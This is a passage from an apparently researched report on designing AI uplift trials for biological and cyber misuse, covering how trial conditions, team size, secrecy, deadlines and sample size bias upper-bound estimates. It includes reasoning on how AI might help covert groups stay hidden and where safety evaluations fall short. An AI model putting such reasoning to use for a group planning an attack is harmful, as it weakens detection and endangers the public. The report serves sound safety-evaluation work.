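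The graders also estimated how likely security forces were to stop each plot. A paper test can therefore partly account for detection, which Active Site did not attempt to do in its laboratory trial.

### Networks that nobody defends

Nobody defended the target systems in RAND's cyber trial or its retest. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter attacks. They acknowledge that such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

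Active defenders would lower success rates in both arms, but they could increase the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. A defender who eventually shuts attackers out has much the same effect as a deadline. When AI mainly saves time, the ratio is highest early on, so people with AI might get in before the defender reacts, while people without it might run out of time. The ratio would fall if AI led people to take more conspicuous steps.

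Defenders can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests that measure only attackers leave out this "counterbalancing uplift". A trial could measure a large gain for attackers even if defenders with the same models had gained more.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a more realistic test, a contest in which each team attacks its opponents while defending its own copy of the same system. The researchers ran attacking and defending AI agents at the same time but didn't compare people with and without AI, so the results don't measure how defenders would change uplift for human attackers.

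### What secrecy costs a group

Members of a trial team can talk freely, ask the organizers about the rules and keep the same teammates throughout, while a group planning a crime has to hide. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines whether the tools such groups use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. A review republished by Social Science Space (2015) summarizes his argument as a trade-off between control and secrecy in terrorist organizations generally. Leaders need to know what their members are doing, but supervising them increases the risk of detection.

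Secrecy also makes learning harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that threat assessments pay too much attention to written information and too little to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words. Some of this knowledge belongs to a team as a whole, and much of it is lost when the team splits up. Most covert programs start with little relevant expertise, and organizing to avoid detection makes it harder to gain more.

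Her main evidence comes from the weapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *ISSF Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book in which she compared them. The American program spent almost three decades building research, production and testing facilities but never produced a weapon that met the military's needs. The Soviet program had even more money and staff but also fell short of its goals.

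One Soviet factory took five years to produce something that another institute had already designed, even though its staff had extensive written instructions. The staff succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

Losing or moving staff also set programs back. Iraq's government replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo lost practical knowledge when it moved its work to avoid attention. Even outside covert groups, the US nuclear weapons industry had trouble making a warhead component it had made before, after experienced staff retired.

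An invented example shows how the need for secrecy can reduce the benefit of extra people and time. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of exposing the group in any month. One person has a 78% chance of staying hidden for a year, and a group of five has a 30% chance. In the earlier example of pooled attempts, one person without AI succeeded 6% of the time and a group of five 26.6%. If the project takes a year and exposure ends it, those rates fall to 4.7% and 7.9%. The group is then 1.7 times as likely to succeed as one person, down from 4.4 times, even before counting any process loss.

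The history is weaker evidence for an upper bound than it may seem. In the roundtable, Jacques Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. A program can fail to make a dependable battlefield weapon and still be able to kill many people. Hymans notes that an accident at one Soviet site might have killed tens of thousands. He also suggests that the Soviet program's size and fragmentation may have helped it by protecting scientists from political interference. Five programs are too few to separate the effects of secrecy, management and skill, but they do show that years of work and a large staff don't guarantee success.

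### Whether AI could ease these limits

AI might reduce a group's need to choose between loyal members and skilled ones. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that people with the motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources, and that AI could narrow this gap. A group might then need fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who could expose it. If each member has a 2% chance of exposing the group each month, a group of three has a 48% chance of staying hidden for a year, compared with 30% for a group of five.

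Saving time would also matter more to a covert group, because every extra month adds to the risk of discovery. If AI let five people finish in six months instead of a year, their chance of staying hidden would rise from 30% to 55%. However, a group that used a commercial AI service would also risk the company noticing.

Researchers disagree about how far AI can replace practical experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. A single success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how often people fail. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living organisms.

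Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that AI's instructions are still only written information, and that people without the relevant skills can't tell when the instructions are wrong. Active Site's results partly support both sides. Over half of the novices without AI succeeded at upkeep, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

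There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI eases the organizational problems. None of the main trials included a group that had to hide, recruit its own members or replace people who left, although Romero-Severson and colleagues say that uplift for groups and institutions matters for some threats. The historical programs all predate today's AI. AI successfully substituted for a colleague at Procter & Gamble, which makes it plausible that a covert group could manage with fewer people, but those employees were working openly on a lawful task for one day.

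### How each feature is likely to bias a trial

The table compares trial results with what a determined group could achieve in a real attempt. "Too high" means the trial probably overstates the group's chance of success.

| Feature of the trial | Success rates | Uplift | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped workspace and supplied materials | Too high, unless the group already has them | Difference probably too large; ratio uncertain | Strong reasons for the effect on success; no trial has measured the effect on uplift |
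| Tasks split into separate parts | Too high | Too small if AI helps at every stage; otherwise uncertain | Moderate for success, weak for uplift |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high with AI, if the group would face safeguards | Too large for the same groups; little bias for others | Moderate: Amazon's repeat test and RAND's refusals |
| Plans graded on paper | Too high if readers take a good plan for a successful attack | Probably too large | Moderate, but only from comparing different trials |
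| No active defenders | Too high | Uncertain | Strong reasons for the effect on success; almost no evidence on uplift |
| No need for secrecy | Too high | Uncertain | Moderate for success, from a few historical cases; almost none for uplift |
| Short deadline | Too low | Uncertain: depends on whether AI saves time or raises the ceiling | Strong for success on hard tasks, weak for uplift |
| People working alone | Usually too low | Uncertain | Strong for success, from experiments on groups; one office experiment on uplift |
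| Little skill or effort in using AI | Too low with AI | Probably too small | Moderate: models alone often beat novices who used them |
| Weak motivation | Probably too low | Uncertain | Weak: no trial varied pay at random |

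## What a trial would need to support an upper bound

A trial can support an upper bound for a determined group only if its participants have at least the advantages the group would have. None of the trials described so far meets that condition. Most gave people less time and fewer colleagues than such a group would have, even when they supplied better equipment. The most direct remedy is to run a longer trial with teams, but that requires far more people, and more can go wrong over a longer period.

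### How many teams a trial needs

Suppose nobody in a trial's AI arm succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare success. If each of n independent participants or teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

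With 75 people working alone in the AI arm, the limit is 3.9%. If the same people work in teams of five, there are only 15 results and the limit rises to 18.1%.

| How 150 people work | Results in each arm | Upper limit if nobody succeeds | People needed in each arm for a 3.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75 | 3.9% | 75 |
| In teams of three | 25 | 11.3% | 225 |
| In teams of five | 15 | 18.1% | 375 |

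A solo trial can also give a limit for teams if their members only pool independent attempts. When each person's chance is at most 3.9%, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives a team of five a chance of at most 18.1%, exactly the limit from 15 real teams. A team trial is therefore no more precise for the same number of people, but its limit also covers gains from working together, such as catching each other's mistakes.

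Exercises with very few teams rule out little. When five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario with Claude Mythos 5, reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. With five teams, the upper limit on the success rate is 45%, so the result is consistent with almost half of such teams writing a plan without critical gaps.

Differences between the arms are also harder to detect with teams. If no team in the control arm succeeds, at least 4 of 15 teams with AI (27%) must succeed for a significant result in a one-sided test. With 75 individuals in each arm, 5 successes (7%) are enough.

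Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. If 5% of teams succeeded without AI and 25% with it, a trial would need about 80 teams in each arm, or about 800 people in total if each team had five members. At the stricter significance threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it would need about 1,200 people. Those guidelines estimate that testing an interaction, such as whether AI helps teams more than individuals, takes about four times the sample needed to measure a main effect.

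Scoring each team member separately recovers only part of the lost information, because teammates' scores tend to be similar. If those scores have a correlation of ρ, then n people in teams of m provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) people working alone. With a correlation of 0.3, 75 people in teams of five provide about as much information as 34 people working alone.

### What goes wrong in longer trials

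In Active Site's trial, 16% of participants left early or missed too many sessions over eight weeks. If people dropped out at that rate for 24 weeks, 41% would be gone, and 93% of five-person teams would have lost at least one member. A real group would lose people too, but it could look for replacements.

Counting dropouts as failures also makes an upper limit too low. Suppose 12 of 75 people drop out and none of the others succeed. Excluding those 12 raises the limit from 3.9% to 4.6%, which is still too low if they would have done better than the people who stayed.

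The AI models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues at least knew what had changed when they gave their AI arm two new models partway through, but participants had the second one for only about the last five sessions.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of running uplift trials. One, working on a cybersecurity trial, had noticed that what was supposedly the same model now refused more requests. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the result applies to a series of models rather than one. If some participants get the update before others, the trial no longer compares one kind of AI access with none.

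Some interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version of a model for the length of a trial. That would make the result easier to interpret, but a group working for months would switch to better models as they came out. A long trial with a fixed model would therefore probably understate what such a group could do by the end.

Results also become dated before they are published. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked at papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. At the time of testing, the median paper's models were already 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That lag was growing by about four points a year.

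The researchers had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points, so the larger figure is less certain. Few of these papers are uplift trials, but the problem is worse in long trials because the delay includes the trial itself.

### Help that crosses between arms

Longer or larger trials also give participants with AI access more chances to pass on what the AI told them to the control arm. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this from control participants using AI themselves, but both make uplift look smaller. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If a fifth of the control arm gets the full benefit of AI secondhand, its success rate rises to 12% and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.67.

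This kind of leak leaves the AI arm's success rate at 20%, so the trial can still support an upper limit on what people can achieve with AI, but not an upper limit on uplift.

Sharing tips within the AI arm causes a different problem. The formula for the upper limit assumes independent attempts, and 75 people who swap tips provide less information than 75 who don't. Shared equipment can also link people's results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that one participant might contaminate a shared workspace and ruin the next user's samples.

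Active Site blocked AI tools and kept its arms in separate rooms. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested staggering the arms' schedules and letting people admit after the trial to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Teammates will inevitably share some information, so researchers running team trials have to assign whole teams to one arm or the other.

A bonus for success would make the problem worse by giving people in the control arm a reason to cheat.

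### Running trials between releases

One of the people who ran Active Site's trial drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR. The most basic is that careful trials don't fit developers' schedules, because developers usually have only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

The essay proposes testing every new model with quick benchmarks and running in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are a good guide. This schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, and a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

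The essay describes the trial's $1.9 million cost as affordable; LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, cost an estimated $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year.

Cost could matter more for team trials. Getting the 3.9% limit with teams of five would take 375 people in each arm, or 750 in total. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, that would cost about $9.3 million. The real figure would probably be lower because some costs don't depend on the number of participants, but a longer trial would cost more per person.

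The essay advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since development can take months. Starting early would also limit the harm if a trial missed a real danger.

### What trial reports leave out

Readers need to know a trial's deadline to judge how it affected the result. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often omit it: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The reports can also leave it unclear whether participants answered multiple-choice questions or carried out a long planning exercise. Three of the 16 trials the interviewees discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

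STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Several would help a reader judge a claimed upper bound. Under these criteria, developers should say which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they should show it to an independent body and include a statement from that body.

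The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials. It lists time as a common limitation, because what a novice can learn from AI in days may differ greatly from what they can learn in weeks or months. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted also thought written plans were a very doubtful substitute for real attempts.

People outside the company may have seen details that a public report leaves out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share more with bodies such as national AI safety institutes than they publish. That may be enough for a government, but other researchers can't check the conclusion.

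### Why a success shows more than a failure

If a well-resourced team completes a task with AI, the trial shows that such a team can do it, at least under the trial's conditions. A team that fails might still have succeeded with another month, a different member or a better approach.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to put numbers on this difference. Kaur writes about tests of AI models, but the mathematics also applies to teams. Let q₁ be the chance that a trial produces a success if teams of this kind have the capability, and q₀ the chance that it appears to produce one if they don't. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that the capability exists by:

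((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose that before a trial, it seems equally likely that determined teams could or couldn't complete a certain project with AI. If they could, each team in the trial would have only a 20% chance of finishing by its short deadline, and otherwise none would finish. If five teams fail, the probability that determined teams could complete the project falls from 50% to 25%. If a longer deadline raised a capable team's chance of finishing to 90%, a single failure would lower that probability from 50% to 9%. Getting similar evidence with the short deadline would take 11 failures.

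A success is much more informative than a failure. If judges mistakenly report a success in 1% of trials in which the team lacks the capability, one reported success would raise the probability that the team has it from 50% to about 95%, even with the short deadline. Repeating the result would raise the probability further.

Kaur argues that tests with no dangerous results still have value. Failure is strong evidence when a capable team would almost certainly have succeeded. But in most uplift trials, nobody knows how likely a capable team would have been to succeed in the time allowed.

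A single success among five teams is also limited evidence, because it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 1%. If the trial has no control arm, a success shows what a team with AI can do, which matters for an upper bound, but not how much AI contributed, since the team might have succeeded without it.

### Alternatives to a large team trial

A few well-resourced expert teams could provide such a success at a fraction of the cost of a large trial. The exercise in which pairs used Claude Mythos 5 to design crop protection shows that developers can already organize small tests of this kind, at least on paper. But if every team failed, the result would provide little evidence about what other teams might do with more time.

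Testing AI agents alone is cheaper still, and researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, whereas a human trial needs new participants each time, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people or groups without AI, AI alone, and people or groups with AI. If the agent succeeds, a team that can run it and recognize a good result should be able to succeed too. This is why RAND's retest was valuable. But the agent's score isn't an upper bound for a team, because people might supply the judgment or hands-on work that was missing when the agent failed.

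Some interviewees also favored measuring progress on each part of a task, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. If teams in a longer trial made no recorded progress for weeks, that would be more reason to think extra time wouldn't help. But a team could be stuck for weeks and then find the answer, so a lack of progress is weaker evidence than a completed project.

Another option is to add a safety margin to the result of a short trial. STREAM comes close to this by asking developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. Its sample text includes an illustrative prediction of a 1.3-fold improvement within three to four months.

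A margin of that size could be far too small for a group with more time. In the earlier five-step example, 5.3% of people with AI finished by day 20 and 97% by day 100, so the margin would have to be a factor of 18. In the ceiling example, 25% finished by day 50 and 39% by day 200, so a factor of 1.6 would be enough. Choosing the right margin requires knowing which pattern applies, and a short trial often can't show that. The margin would also have to allow for a larger team.

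Expert forecasts can cover untested conditions, but they have been unreliable so far. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of people without AI and 85.5% of people with it would complete the assembly task, but only 18% and 16% did. They also assumed that 58% of people with AI would succeed at upkeep, and 69% did. Forecasts that are too high can still serve as upper bounds, but the upkeep forecast was too low, even though the researchers had tried out the tasks in advance.

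Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. The predictions would be rough because there are so few trials to learn from. Most of those trials also tested people working alone, so a formula based on them would mainly predict solo uplift.

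### What else has to be true

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps needed to get from a model failing tests to the conclusion that it can't help with serious cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Each step in the paper's argument relies on a further claim, such as that the test tasks resemble real attacks or that the developer has considered every important kind of attack. If one of these claims is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every test was accurate.

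An upper bound for a determined group needs a similar set of assumptions.

| What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The trial's task is no harder than the real one | Participants fail because of unclear instructions or an artificial restriction |
| No other route to the same harm is easier | The trial tests one route and the group chooses another |
| Participants are at least as skilled and motivated as the group's members | The group includes a specialist, or spends months learning to use AI well |
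| Participants have as much time, help and computing as the group, or have stopped improving | The trial ends while people are still making progress |
| The group will have no better model or tools | A developer releases a stronger model after the trial |
| The trial has enough independent results | All five teams fail, but almost half of such teams could succeed |

Choosing tasks is especially difficult because an expert group may need no help with the easy parts of an attack but get stuck on one difficult step. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the least sophisticated attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That is reasonable for novices, but a test of easy tasks could miss the help that matters most to an expert group.

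Better statistics can strengthen a null result, but they don't remove the need for these assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Active Site's confidence interval for the core tasks had an upper limit of 2.62. That rules out the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but only under that trial's conditions.

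*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that arguments of this kind depend on choosing the right capability thresholds and on tests that reflect real use. It also predicts that developers will rely on them less in the long run. Once a model can provide dangerous help, its developer has to show instead that safeguards would stop people from getting it.

### How developers treat well-resourced groups

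The commitments that Vaccaro and colleagues quote don't specify how many people might work together or for how long. OpenAI's refers to novices and Anthropic's to individuals, while Google's mentions "high impact cyber attacks" without identifying the attacker. A short solo trial may therefore seem to answer a company's own question, even if it provides little evidence about an organized group.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards consider capable teams. But the company's judgment of Claude Mythos 5 shows that a model can stay below Anthropic's threshold for replacing scarce experts and still increase what such a team could do.

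Goemans and colleagues' template has a similar gap. Its test is whether AI lets an attacker perform as well as someone at the next skill level. An expert team could gain a great deal from AI without moving up a level, so this test might not detect the gain.

The essay for METR criticizes relying on trials alone for these decisions. Users may take months to learn how to get the most from a model, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful, so a trial could underestimate what people will eventually do with it. Paskov and colleagues likewise recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

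The METR essay also calls for studies of expert teams working on new designs, which would be much harder to run than Active Site's trial of novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. The essay urges researchers to start pilot studies now because the methods will take several attempts to get right.
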